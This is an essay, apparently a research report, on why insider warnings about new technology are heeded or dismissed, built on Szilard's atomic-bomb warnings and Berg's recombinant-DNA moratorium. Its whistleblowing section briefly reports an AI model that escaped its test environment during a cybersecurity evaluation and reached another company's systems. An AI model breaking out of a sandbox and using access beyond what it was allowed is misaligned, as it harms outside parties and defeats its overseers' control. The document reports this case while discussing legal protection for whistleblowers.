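# Why insider warnings about emerging technology are dismissed or heeded

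## What is an insider warning, and when does it count as heeded?

An insider warning is an alarm about a technology, raised publicly or with officials by someone who helped create it or works in the field developing it. It can be an open letter, a magazine essay or a private memorandum to a head of state. Scientists and engineers have given such warnings from time to time since the 1930s. Some led to a halt in the work or to a government programme, while others led to little more than a few months of newspaper comment.

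Four cases cover most of that range. The physicist Leo Szilard saw by 1934 that a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases the particles that set off the next, could make a bomb. According to *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), by the research group AI Impacts, he asked the British military to keep his patent secret, pressed fellow physicists to withhold their results, and in 1939 wrote with Albert Einstein to President Roosevelt that Germany might build atomic bombs. In 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking fellow biologists to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which laboratories make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms.

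Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" for general readers. The essay appeared in *Wired* in 2000 and dealt with robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up certain lines of research and knowledge because they are too dangerous. He is the least clearly an insider of the four, since he had built software and not robots or genomes. The last case is a pair of statements from 2023, which AI researchers and others addressed to AI laboratories, governments and the public. An open letter in March called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and a one-sentence statement in May called for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority.

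### Whistleblowing, outside criticism and forecasts

A whistleblower usually reports a wrong, such as an employer breaking a law or deceiving a customer, and can point to some act or document. An insider warning may involve no wrongdoing. Nobody in Berg's field had broken a rule, and Sundaram (2023) notes in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that nobody had yet performed a dangerous experiment.

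An insider who warns of a danger may have less legal protection than one who reports lawbreaking. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter complaining that whistleblower protections deal with illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that, during a cybersecurity evaluation, broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. If an employee had foreseen this and told a government agency, it is unclear whether American law would have protected them, because the rules for private-sector staff mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing.

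Legislators have started to protect employees who report a danger even when no rule has been broken. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, does this for some employees. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the protection applies only to staff with responsibility for critical safety incidents, and only to certain risks of death or serious injury to more than fifty people or of over a billion dollars in damage. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further and cover any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Senators introduced it in May 2025 and offered nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that even this wording would probably exclude fears of highly speculative future harms, as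 well as anything an employee tells the press. An essay like Joy's would be excluded for both reasons. SB 53 and the federal bill therefore cover only the insider warnings that most resemble a report of a specific hazard to the authorities.

Outside criticism comes from people who do not work in the field. H. G. Wells described a world with nuclear weapons in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, eighteen years before the discovery of the neutron, but he had no part in nuclear physics, and it is not clear that he meant the book as a warning. Outsiders can be right, but insiders have knowledge that others lack, and usually a stake in the work. According to the 2024 letter, for example, AI companies know a great deal about their systems that they do not publish. An insider's stake can make a warning more striking, but it can also make a reassurance suspect. After physicists published reports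 in 1999 on whether a new particle collider might destroy the Earth, a fellow physicist, Adrian Kent, argued that experts with no stake in such experiments should help judge them. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes that dispute and several like it.

In *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) describe warnings as a variable mix of knowledge claims, relevance claims and action claims. These are roughly claims about what is going to happen, why it should matter to the listener, and what the listener should do. A forecast can contain only the knowledge claim. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, remarked in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" if intelligent machines became possible. As it stands, that remark is an insider's forecast, because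 it contains no request that anyone could heed or refuse.

### Four levels of response

The response to a warning can reach four levels. The lowest is attention, where people read or hear about the warning. The second is endorsement, where peers or officials say the warner has a point. The third is institutional action, where a body with authority adopts a rule, a programme or a budget. The highest is changed conduct, where the people who do the work do it differently or stop.

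Suppose a chemist who helped develop a new insulating foam comes to suspect that it gives off a poisonous gas in house fires. She writes to a trade journal and asks builders to keep the foam out of bedrooms until someone has tested it. Newspapers report on the letter (attention). Two hundred chemists sign a message of support, and the health minister calls the matter serious (endorsement). The building authority bans the foam from bedrooms pending tests (institutional action), and builders stop putting it there (changed conduct). The process can stall at any stage. For example, the minister's statement may not lead to a ban, and builders may ignore a ban if the authority never inspects their work.

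A warning counts as heeded if it led to institutional action or a change in conduct in the direction the warner asked for. It counts as dismissed if people ignored it, ridiculed it, or discussed it without acting. Direction matters because an authority that responded to the chemist by subsidising the foam would have acted without heeding her. The definition is somewhat harsh. A warning counts as dismissed even if people discussed it respectfully, or if an essay slowly influenced a student to choose a different career, though that kind of influence is nearly impossible to trace. Some cases are hard to classify under any definition, such as when a warner asks for a ban and gets a committee, and for these the level of response is more informative than the label.

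The levels also need not come in order. Berg's fellow biologists stopped their experiments before any agency had a rule on the subject.

Counting readers or signatures may not show whether a warning was heeded, because what spreads a message widely may do little to get it acted on. The best numbers on this come from research on how social science gets used. In *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001) asked Canadian social scientists what had become of their research over the previous five years, using a six-step scale that starts with sending results to practitioners and ends with practitioners applying them. Of 1,229 respondents, 868 had sent their results to practitioners, 800 thought the recipients had read and understood them, and 412, a third of the total, reported an application.

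Effort spent on dissemination, such as meetings to present results, made it more likely that practitioners received the results and then cited them. It had no detectable effect on whether the results influenced a decision or were put to use. The audience's receptivity predicted success at each of the first five steps. The survey relies on scholars' own reports about ordinary findings, so its percentages do not carry over to warnings about technology. But publicity is a form of dissemination, so the survey gives some reason to expect that publicity helps most near the bottom of the scale.

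A warning can be widely heard without changing the rules, as in the dispute over whether to send radio messages to possible extraterrestrials. Stephen Hawking made headlines in 2010 by calling it a bad idea. Around the same time, a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics, the nearest thing the field has to a regulator, revised its declaration of principles for the first time in over twenty years, but AI Impacts found no mention of sending messages in the new version. By contrast, almost nobody knew of Szilard's patent, yet the British Admiralty agreed in 1936 to keep it secret.

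### Heeded, reasonable, real

Whether people heeded a warning is a separate question from whether it was reasonable given the evidence at the time, and from whether the danger turned out to be real. People often confuse these questions, assuming that a warning must have been sound if a government acted on it, or foolish if the danger never materialized.

Berg's own later judgement pulls them apart nicely. Looking back in 2007, he said that he and his colleagues had "overestimated the risks", but that without data "it was sensible to choose the prudent approach". On that account biologists heeded the warning, the warning was reasonable, and the danger was small. (Berg is a judge in his own case here, but the admission that he overestimated the risk hardly flatters him.)

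A false alarm is a warning about a danger that later evidence shows was absent or very small. Such a warning can still be reasonable. During the wartime project to build the atomic bomb, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They did the calculations, which made sense whether the danger was tiny or nonexistent, and went ahead. Arthur Compton, who led one of the project's laboratories, reportedly said afterwards that he would have stopped if the chance had come out above about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists, rejected any such probability and insisted that ignition was impossible.

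Heeding a warning isn't always the right response, either. Most studies of warnings focus on disasters that happened after nobody listened, which makes listening look like the obvious solution. *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats* (Meyer, 2016) covers both under-reaction and over-reaction. In the 2009 swine flu outbreak, the World Health Organization judged the spread of the virus correctly but was slow to recognise and say that it was no more lethal than ordinary flu, and many countries over-reacted. A year later, aviation authorities closed the skies over northern Europe because of volcanic ash from Iceland, under a rule against flying through ash at any concentration. The closure disrupted ten million passengers' journeys and cost the industry more than 1.7 billion dollars before the authorities changed how they measured the ash and began to let flights resume.

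To judge such cases fairly, Meyer separates failures that people could have avoided with the knowledge and means they had from costs that became visible only afterwards. The same distinction can be applied to warnings, by judging whether a warning was reasonable from what was known at the time and using later evidence to judge whether the danger was real.

### What hindsight does to the record

All three judgements usually come after the outcome is known, and knowing the outcome distorts each of them.

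Hindsight can distort even reception, which looks like the safest of the three because it seems to need only a count of who warned and who acted. *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019) disputes the standard account that governments ignored plentiful early warnings of the Rwandan genocide of 1994. It argues that most of the sources later writers cite contained no actual warning, and that the picture they gave at the time was more ambiguous than those writers claim. In *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), Meyer, De Franco and Otto argue more broadly that research on preventing wars has over-counted warnings and exaggerated how persuasive they were, when much of the warning content was hedged, opaque or buried in routine reporting. Their subject is war, where the warners are mostly analysts, diplomats and campaigners, but anyone who reads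 old physics correspondence already knowing about Hiroshima could over-count warnings in the same way.

Hindsight also changes what seems reasonable, because people who know what happened overestimate what anyone could have known beforehand. In 1934, physicists could reasonably doubt Szilard's idea for a weapon, since nobody had discovered fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei on which the bomb depends. Now that we know the bomb worked, Szilard looks prescient and the physicists who took no interest for the next five years look obtuse. After decades of mostly safe experiments, on the other hand, it is easy to mistake Berg's caution for timidity.

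The third judgement, whether the danger was real, would be difficult even if people had perfect memories, because heeding a warning can remove the evidence that it was needed. If informed opinion is evenly divided, there might be a 50 per cent chance that the danger is real, with a one in five chance of causing a disaster, and a 50 per cent chance that it does not exist. If everyone ignores the warning and no disaster follows, the probability that the danger was real drops from 50 per cent to about 44 (0.5 × 0.8, divided by 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1). If people heed the warning and the precaution works completely, no disaster follows whether the danger was real or not, so the probability stays at 50 per cent. The absence of a disaster is therefore only weak evidence against a warning that people ignored. When they fully acted on the warning, it is not evidence either way.

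Judging whether a heeded warning was accurate requires evidence of what would have happened if people had ignored it. Sometimes theory supplies that evidence, as it did for the fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Sometimes people can relax a precaution gradually and watch the results. Recombinant DNA research continued under guidelines, the experiments proved mostly safe, and the authorities scaled back many of the rules. Gradual relaxation can't serve as a test when the first bad result would be human extinction, which the signatories of the May 2023 statement feared from AI. Whether their warning is accurate is still an open question.

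### Four candidate explanations

How a warning was received is easier to study than whether it was accurate, though four cases are a small sample and all were prominent enough to leave a record. For warnings about war, Meyer and colleagues single out six factors, including how hard the threat is to diagnose, how credible the warners are, how many other problems compete for attention, and which policies officials already favour. For warnings about technology, there are four main candidate factors.

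- Who warned: audiences act on a warning when the speaker has high source credibility, meaning that they take the speaker to be both expert and trustworthy.
- How concrete the warning was: people respond to a danger they can picture and to a request they can carry out, and let vaguer alarms pass.
- When it came: a warning succeeds if it arrives while the technology is still easy to redirect, or just after a focusing event, a sudden and visible incident that puts a neglected problem on the political agenda.
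- Whose interests it served: governments and companies heed the warnings that suit them, whatever the merits, and resist those that would cost them money, power or freedom of action.

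## Why were some of Szilard's warnings about the atomic bomb acted on and others ignored?

Between 1934 and 1945 Leo Szilard warned about atomic weapons at least six times, alone or with colleagues. He asked different people for different things, and the results ranged from a working ban on publication to a petition that never reached the president. Because the same man was behind every warning, his career is a good test of how much depends on the messenger. He was an unemployed refugee in 1934 and the chief physicist of a wartime laboratory by 1945, yet his last warnings were the least successful, which suggests that his standing did not decide the results.

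### A secret patent

In the summer of 1934 Szilard applied for a British patent on a chain reaction driven by neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei. He offered it to the armed services on condition that they keep it secret. The War Office declined, and its director of artillery, Coombes, saw "no reason to keep the specification secret" as far as his department was concerned. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online history of the bomb, dates the refusal to October 1935 and the British acceptance to February 1936.

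Szilard now had a better go-between, though the physics had not improved in those four months. The Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann placed the patent with the Admiralty "almost as a courtesy", according to Szilard's biographer in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William Lanouette's Interview* (2014). Lanouette adds that Szilard had already told the British head of General Electric about a power source that would make coal and oil obsolete, and the Army about a weapon that would make warfare obsolete, and that both had merely thanked him politely.

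Whether anyone heeded this warning depends on what Szilard wanted. If he wanted secrecy, he got it, and an institution acted on his warning. In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, says he thinks Szilard also hoped that technical staff, who would have to examine a secret military patent closely, would then pay for research into whether the idea worked, but they didn't. Grace's longer study of Szilard leaves his motive open. According to *New report*, a summary by the study's publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), she concludes that the patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

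The officials had some excuse, because fission had not yet been discovered. Szilard was imagining something closer to artificial radioactivity, in which a neutron makes an atom unstable and the atom then releases another neutron or two. Wellerstein told Grace that the patent had "the germ of a good idea" among a lot of wrong ones, and that no experiment supported any of them. Szilard himself lost faith in the idea after his experiments on the element indium came to nothing, and in December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty suggesting that it drop the patent, as he recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968). Within weeks he heard that German chemists had split uranium, and he sent a telegram cancelling the letter.

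### Keeping fission out of the journals

The discovery of fission made the danger much easier to believe in. If a splitting uranium nucleus gave off neutrons, a chain reaction was possible. In early 1939 Szilard asked physicists in the United States, Britain and France not to publish any such finding, so that German physicists would not learn of it. The physicists he asked could withhold their papers without asking any government.

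Enrico Fermi, an Italian Nobel laureate then at Columbia University, had the same idea about neutrons. His first response to Szilard's plea for secrecy was "Nuts!" He put the chance of a chain reaction at about ten per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that ten per cent is hardly remote if it might kill you. By Szilard's account, he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

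On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons, using a gram of radium that Szilard had rented with $2,000 borrowed from an inventor. Fermi's team saw them too. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* and asked the journal to hold them back. Fermi still wanted to publish but agreed to follow the majority. Then news came that Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris, to whom Szilard had written a month earlier, had sent a report to *Nature*.

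Szilard still wanted to withhold the results. He argued that Joliot-Curie would change his mind once he noticed that the Americans could read his results but he could not read theirs. Fermi thought this made no sense, and they left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department. After some weeks Pegram chose to publish. According to Szilard, this was partly because Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois knew the Columbia results and concluded that they had leaked. In fact, Szilard had told the physicist about them under a promise of secrecy.

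A second French paper, on 22 April, gave the number of neutrons. The philosopher Toby Ord relates in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) that German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week later, and their war office immediately started a project. Grace holds that Joliot-Curie's publication set off weapons programmes in several countries. Ord points out that Fermi and Joliot-Curie had a conflict of interest, because each wanted credit for his discoveries. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, opposed secrecy on principle. He thought open science could rise above national disputes and that secrecy would wreck it.

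For a few weeks, Szilard got further than most people who raise warnings ever do. Wellerstein credits him with persuading American, British and Danish scientists to keep quiet, so his warning changed how they acted. The effort failed because it relied on a voluntary ban among competitors, which holds only while all of them keep to it, and one laboratory was enough to end it.

The question of secrecy came up again a year later, in the spring of 1940, when Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons. The measurement mattered because graphite might slow neutrons enough to keep a reaction going. Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram sided with Szilard, and this time the figure stayed secret. In May, Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a draft paper on how a reactor might produce a new bomb material, now called plutonium, and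 asked whether he should publish it. Szilard told him he would prefer that he wait, and Turner did.

Szilard was making much the same request as in 1939, to mostly the same people. But Europe was now at war, and the head of the department supported him. He had also become known as the person to ask about secrecy, which is why Turner wrote to him, so who was asking also made some difference.

It's hard to say how much the second ban achieved. German physicists measured graphite wrongly and came to rely on heavy water, a scarce alternative, from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord thinks Fermi's silence probably helped keep them reliant on heavy water. But he also notes that Soviet physicists published a correct account of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, which the Germans seem not to have noticed. According to MIRI, Grace estimates that Szilard's efforts probably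 slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because the project was far behind for other reasons.

### Einstein's letter and six thousand dollars

The American government heard about fission before Albert Einstein wrote to it. In March 1939 Fermi explained the possibilities to a Navy committee in his usual cautious way. Nothing followed, though one of the Navy's advisers asked a colleague whether Fermi was a Fascist. In July Szilard asked the same adviser for money, and the adviser replied that the Navy had almost no way to support such research.

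Szilard next worried that Germany might buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. Einstein knew the Belgian queen, so Szilard and his fellow Hungarian Eugene Wigner drove to Long Island to ask for his help. The planned letter to Belgium became a letter to Roosevelt after Szilard met Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew the president and promised to deliver it by hand. Szilard drafted a long version and a short one because he did not know how much the president would read. Einstein signed the long one, dated 2 August 1939. In it he warned that Germany might be working on bombs of a new kind and urged the government to support faster research. Szilard recalled that he wanted the government's approval more than its money, since with that approval he could raise funds privately.

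Sachs did not see Roosevelt until October. The president then set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, with one officer from the Army and one from the Navy. At its first meeting, on 21 October, somebody raised the question of money, and Szilard said he needed about $2,000 for graphite and perhaps $6,000 in all. The Army's representative, Lieutenant Colonel Keith Adamson, replied at length that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars, not weapons. Wigner answered very politely that if this was so, the Army's budget could perhaps be cut, and Adamson told them they could have their money.

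The $6,000 arrived in the spring of 1940. Szilard later found it incredible that between June 1939 and that spring nobody in the United States ran any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium. He regained the committee's attention with a threat to publish. In February he sent the *Physical Review* a paper describing how to build a reactor from uranium and graphite, and Einstein told the White House through Sachs that it would appear unless somebody stopped it. The committee met in April and asked Szilard to hold the paper back.

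In June Briggs convened a group of scientific advisers, including Szilard, Fermi and Wigner, and began by telling them that he would dissolve the group when the meeting ended. They were discussing spending around half a million dollars. If the money produced nothing, Congress might investigate, and it would look bad that the advice had come from foreigners and a recent citizen. Work on uranium then stopped for about six months, until the engineer and administrator Vannevar Bush took over the committee and Columbia received a $40,000 contract.

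The government heeded Szilard and Einstein, but the case shows that institutional action can be very limited. The government formed a committee with $6,000 and a sceptical colonel among its members, and this counts as the same level of response as a national programme.

### Did the letter produce the Manhattan Project?

By Ord's count, the United States spent about $15 million on fission in the three years after the letter Einstein signed reached Roosevelt, and more than a hundred times as much in the three years after that. This delay fits badly with popular accounts, which usually go straight from the letter to Hiroshima. Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, for instance, says the letter "eventually" led to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. The developments between the letter and the increase in spending took place mostly in Britain.

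In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in England, calculated that a bomb made of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, might need only a pound or two of it. An earlier French estimate had been in tons. The British government set up the MAUD committee to investigate, and by July 1941 the committee had completed a report. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 3,600 tons of TNT, and that a plant to make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. The committee expected a bomb by the end of 1943.

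The British sent this report to Briggs, who filed it away without showing it to his own scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered. He told Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, what the British had found, and both urged officials in Washington to act. Bush then took the official report to Roosevelt, who approved a huge expansion in one meeting. General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942.

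Grace finds that the uranium committee does not appear to have caused this acceleration. Wellerstein goes further and doubts that the bomb's timetable would have changed much if Einstein had never written, because the Navy's research laboratory was already looking into fission and another committee would have formed by 1940. He admits that this is speculation, and he allows that the committee may have kept some physicists on uranium who would otherwise have moved to other war work. The committee also paid for the graphite that Fermi measured. But its chairman took no action on the British report for months, so the committee might even have delayed the bomb overall.

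Ord is kinder to Szilard, crediting him with the largest role in getting the American government involved at all. I don't think the two judgements conflict.

The British report is a much better explanation than the letter for why the United States had a bomb in 1945, though the letter helps to explain why it had a uranium committee in 1939.

The MAUD report also badly underestimated costs, and the American plants for uranium-235 came to more than forty times its figure. But the report gave Bush a weight, a yield, a cost and a date that he could show the president in 1941. Szilard could only tell officials in 1939 that a chain reaction might be possible.

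### Three attempts in 1945

By the spring of 1945 Germany was beaten, and Szilard now feared that using the bomb on Japan would start a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. In January 1944, however, he had urged Bush to speed up the work, arguing that the public would not grasp the weapon's power, or make the sacrifices peace required, unless it was used in the war. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a short biography from the US Department of Energy, records both positions.

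Szilard tried Roosevelt first, with a memorandum on international control and another letter of introduction from Einstein. Roosevelt died on 12 April with that letter unopened on his desk. Acquaintances in Kansas City then helped Szilard reach the new president's staff, who sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Szilard told Byrnes that the United States should not drop the bomb on Japan, warned him about an arms race, and proposed that scientists advise the cabinet directly.

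Byrnes heard Szilard's warning but rejected all of it. By Byrnes's own account, Szilard's manner and his wish to take part in policy "made an unfavorable impression on me". But Byrnes also had two arguments that a more tactful physicist would have faced too. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that he thought possession of the bomb would make the Russians easier to manage in Eastern Europe. Szilard also remembered him saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

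The next attempt went through official channels. James Franck, a Nobel laureate at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired a committee of seven that included Szilard. In a report dated 11 June, they advised the secretary of war against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb first in an uninhabited place. Arthur Compton, who ran the laboratory, forwarded the report with a covering note that played it down. Four days later a panel of four scientists (Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory) answered that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

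The Franck group's report probably came too late in any case. Ten days earlier, on 1 June, the committee advising the president on the bomb had recommended using it as soon as possible and without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002), a talk on the two physicists, concludes from the report's text that the group did not know about this recommendation.

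Szilard's last effort was a petition. In early July he asked colleagues to sign a version that ruled out using the bomb in the current phase of the war, and he got 59 signatures (*Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*). He then wrote a milder version to widen support. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, he and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and rejected them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities first.

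Others signed the petition at Oak Ridge, the project's uranium works in Tennessee, until the military stopped it there as a security risk. The petition made no progress at Los Alamos. Edward Teller, who had helped Szilard in 1939, decided to do nothing. He told Szilard in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (Teller, 1945) that no amount of "fiddling with politics will save our souls". He later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of acting, and that he was ashamed of having listened.

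The chemist Farrington Daniels polled 150 of the Chicago scientists that same month. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) gives the following counts, which indicate how far Szilard's peers agreed with him.

| Preferred course | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
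| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then a chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Szilard's side could add up the last four rows to show that 85 per cent wanted something short of immediate full use, while Groves's side could add up the first two to show that 61 per cent accepted military use in Japan, since nobody had defined a "military demonstration". Szilard had real support among his peers for giving Japan a warning or another chance to surrender, but very little for withholding the bomb altogether.

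None of this reached Truman. Groves insisted that the petition go up the chain of command. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces it from Szilard to Compton, from Compton to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, and from Nichols to Groves, who kept it until August. An assistant to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. (Ord has Byrnes blocking the petition, but he may be mixing it up with the memorandum that Szilard had taken to Byrnes in the spring.)

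Groves, meanwhile, was looking for a way to get rid of Szilard. Groves had kept him under surveillance for years, and in 1943 had ordered the investigation to continue despite its "barreness". Szilard did not help his case when he wrote on a security form that his hobby was "baiting the brass". *Leo Szilard* (Bernstein, 1987) reports that Groves once wanted to imprison him, and that Stimson prevented it.

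On 4 July 1945, while the petition was circulating, Groves wrote to Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell and Churchill's scientific adviser, to ask what Szilard had told him in Washington two years earlier. If Szilard had leaked a secret, he could have been charged under the Espionage Act (Dannen, 1995, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). Cherwell reported no leak and remembered Szilard's security as "good to the point of brusqueness". He said that Szilard had mostly talked about preventing an arms race, which Cherwell had not taken very seriously.

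The other signers had less protection. The file containing Szilard's petition also has two later lists that classify these signers as "Important" or "Not Important", and Dannen infers that officials used the lists to retaliate against them. Most of the signers left the weapons industry, some because they could not get clearance and others by choice.

The warnings that officials ignored in 1945 proved more accurate than the one they had acted on. German scientists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction, let alone built a bomb, and Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known they would fail. Ord still thinks the fear was reasonable, given Germany's early start and industrial capacity. The arms race that Szilard predicted did happen, with the Soviet Union testing a bomb in 1949. It is much less clear that not using the bomb on Japan would have prevented the race,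 since the Soviet Union already had its own programme, and spies inside the American one, before Hiroshima.

### Would a more famous physicist have done better?

Szilard was abrasive, foreign and not well known outside physics. Bohr had none of Szilard's trouble getting access to leaders. Only Einstein was a more famous scientist, and in 1944 Bohr warned both Roosevelt and Churchill in person against an arms race, which Szilard never managed to do with either. Bohr wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, and to prepare for international control.

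Roosevelt listened to Bohr sympathetically and sent him on to London, where Churchill angrily rejected the idea. In September the two leaders signed a note rejecting it at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home. Ord believes that Bohr had convinced Roosevelt. If so, the president's support lasted only until he next talked to Churchill.

Prestige therefore seems to have secured access and a polite hearing, at least from one of the two leaders. Einstein's name had done the same for Szilard in 1939. But there is no sign that prestige changed what either leader was willing to do about the Soviet Union. It also mattered that the government could find prestigious scientists on the other side, since three of the four who rejected the Franck proposal had Nobel Prizes. This case counts against the idea that the 1945 warnings failed because Szilard was the wrong man to give them. It can't settle how much credibility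 matters in general, which experiments can measure better.

### Power, or a very hard problem?

In Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class*, Lerangis argues that some of Szilard's warnings were ignored because scientists could advise but had no power to decide, and no organisation or leverage with which to get it. According to Lerangis, Szilard expected expertise to bring authority, as it did in physics, but officials in Washington treated his expertise as relevant only to technical questions.

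The way Bush and his deputy, the chemist James Conant, treated advice is good evidence that the route a warning took affected whether it was acted on. When a scientist in England urged Conant in 1941 to speed up fission research, Conant judged that the complaint had not come through the proper channels and, as he later wrote, "quickly terminated the conversation and forgot the incident". Bush told Lawrence that he could work through the proper procedure or stay outside altogether. Bush also disregarded an unofficial copy of the MAUD report and went to Roosevelt only when the official one arrived months later. This is close to a controlled comparison because the same content arrived by two routes, although Oliphant and Lawrence had been pressing their case in the meantime.

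Lerangis concedes that the procedure made sense. Bush and Conant needed some way to filter a flood of proposals, each supposedly vital to the war. Bush also knew when to ignore procedure. In 1940, after lining up support around Washington, he got the president to approve his own research organisation in under ten minutes, and he cheerfully admitted that critics were right to call it a grab for authority.

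Power did not reliably help the people who had it, which counts against the thesis. Physicists had complete control over their own papers in 1939, but the publication ban still collapsed. Four scientists had a formal say in June 1945 on whether to use the bomb, and they endorsed using it. Wellerstein told Grace that Bush, too, foresaw an arms race, lobbied Stimson hard for international control during the war, and wrote to Truman in September 1945 that a secret race could lead to "a very unhappy world". Bush had the access and skill that Szilard lacked, but he did not get international control either.

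An alternative explanation is that international control was very hard to achieve. It needed Stalin's agreement as well as Truman's, and some way of inspecting factories in a closed country. A different messenger or channel would not have removed these obstacles. Ord admires Bohr's plan and thinks it would have had little downside, given how much Soviet spies already knew, but he is unsure whether it would have done much to prevent the Cold War.

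It explains less about Japan. Truman could have ordered a delay or a clearer warning without asking Moscow, so the scientists' lack of power probably did matter here. Even with more power, though, they would have faced a project with enormous momentum. In March 1945 Groves told the undersecretary of war that flinching from using the bomb would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work.

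After the war, Szilard won another fight, this time against the military's attempt to keep control of atomic energy. He campaigned in the press and in Congress, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put civilians in charge, though not scientists. Groves was irate and suspected Szilard of having written the act. Szilard had no more formal authority than a year earlier, but he could now argue in public, other scientists had organised alongside him, and he was asking for something Congress could grant by itself.

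## Why did biologists stop their experiments when Berg asked in 1974?

In 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists not to perform certain experiments with recombinant DNA, thirty-five years after Szilard had asked physicists not to publish on fission. Time's *Doomsday* compared the two appeals and found no similar attempt at self-policing in the years between them. Szilard's ban broke down within weeks because a laboratory in Paris published its results. Every civilian laboratory seems to have kept to Berg's for the seven months until an international conference replaced it with safety rules.

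Biologists were about as competitive as physicists. Berg himself had been irritated three years earlier, when another scientist asked him to give up an experiment.

### The warning that Berg received

In 1971 Berg's laboratory at Stanford was working with SV40, a monkey virus that can turn human cells in a dish cancerous. Nobody knew whether it caused cancer in people. Berg suggested that Janet Mertz, a graduate student, put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that biologists like because it multiplies fast, but which also lives in the human gut.

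That June Mertz took a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York and described the plan to her class. Her teacher, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread cancer genes through the population. He telephoned Berg to object. Berg recalled being "quite annoyed" by the call (Grace, 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*), but he then consulted colleagues, and most of them were critical too. He and David Baltimore, a virologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), discussed the plan for a whole evening. They thought the probability of harm was small but could not argue that it was zero. By early 1972 Berg had assured Pollack that his laboratory would not put the virus into *E. coli*.

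Mertz had made up her mind much sooner. She later said she did not want to be responsible even if the chance of disaster was one in 10<sup>30</sup>, and that she had been thinking of the atomic bomb. A chance that small, taken literally, would not justify giving up anything, so she was refusing a kind of responsibility more than estimating a risk. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces her attitude partly to a course at MIT, where she heard about the social dangers of genetic engineering.

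Pollack said he had been the one to object because he knew the techniques well but did not need them, so he could worry "without threatening my own career". If he had been using them, he said, he would probably have found a reason not to worry. Berg and James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, both noticed that biologists tended to consider their own experiments safe and their neighbours' dangerous.

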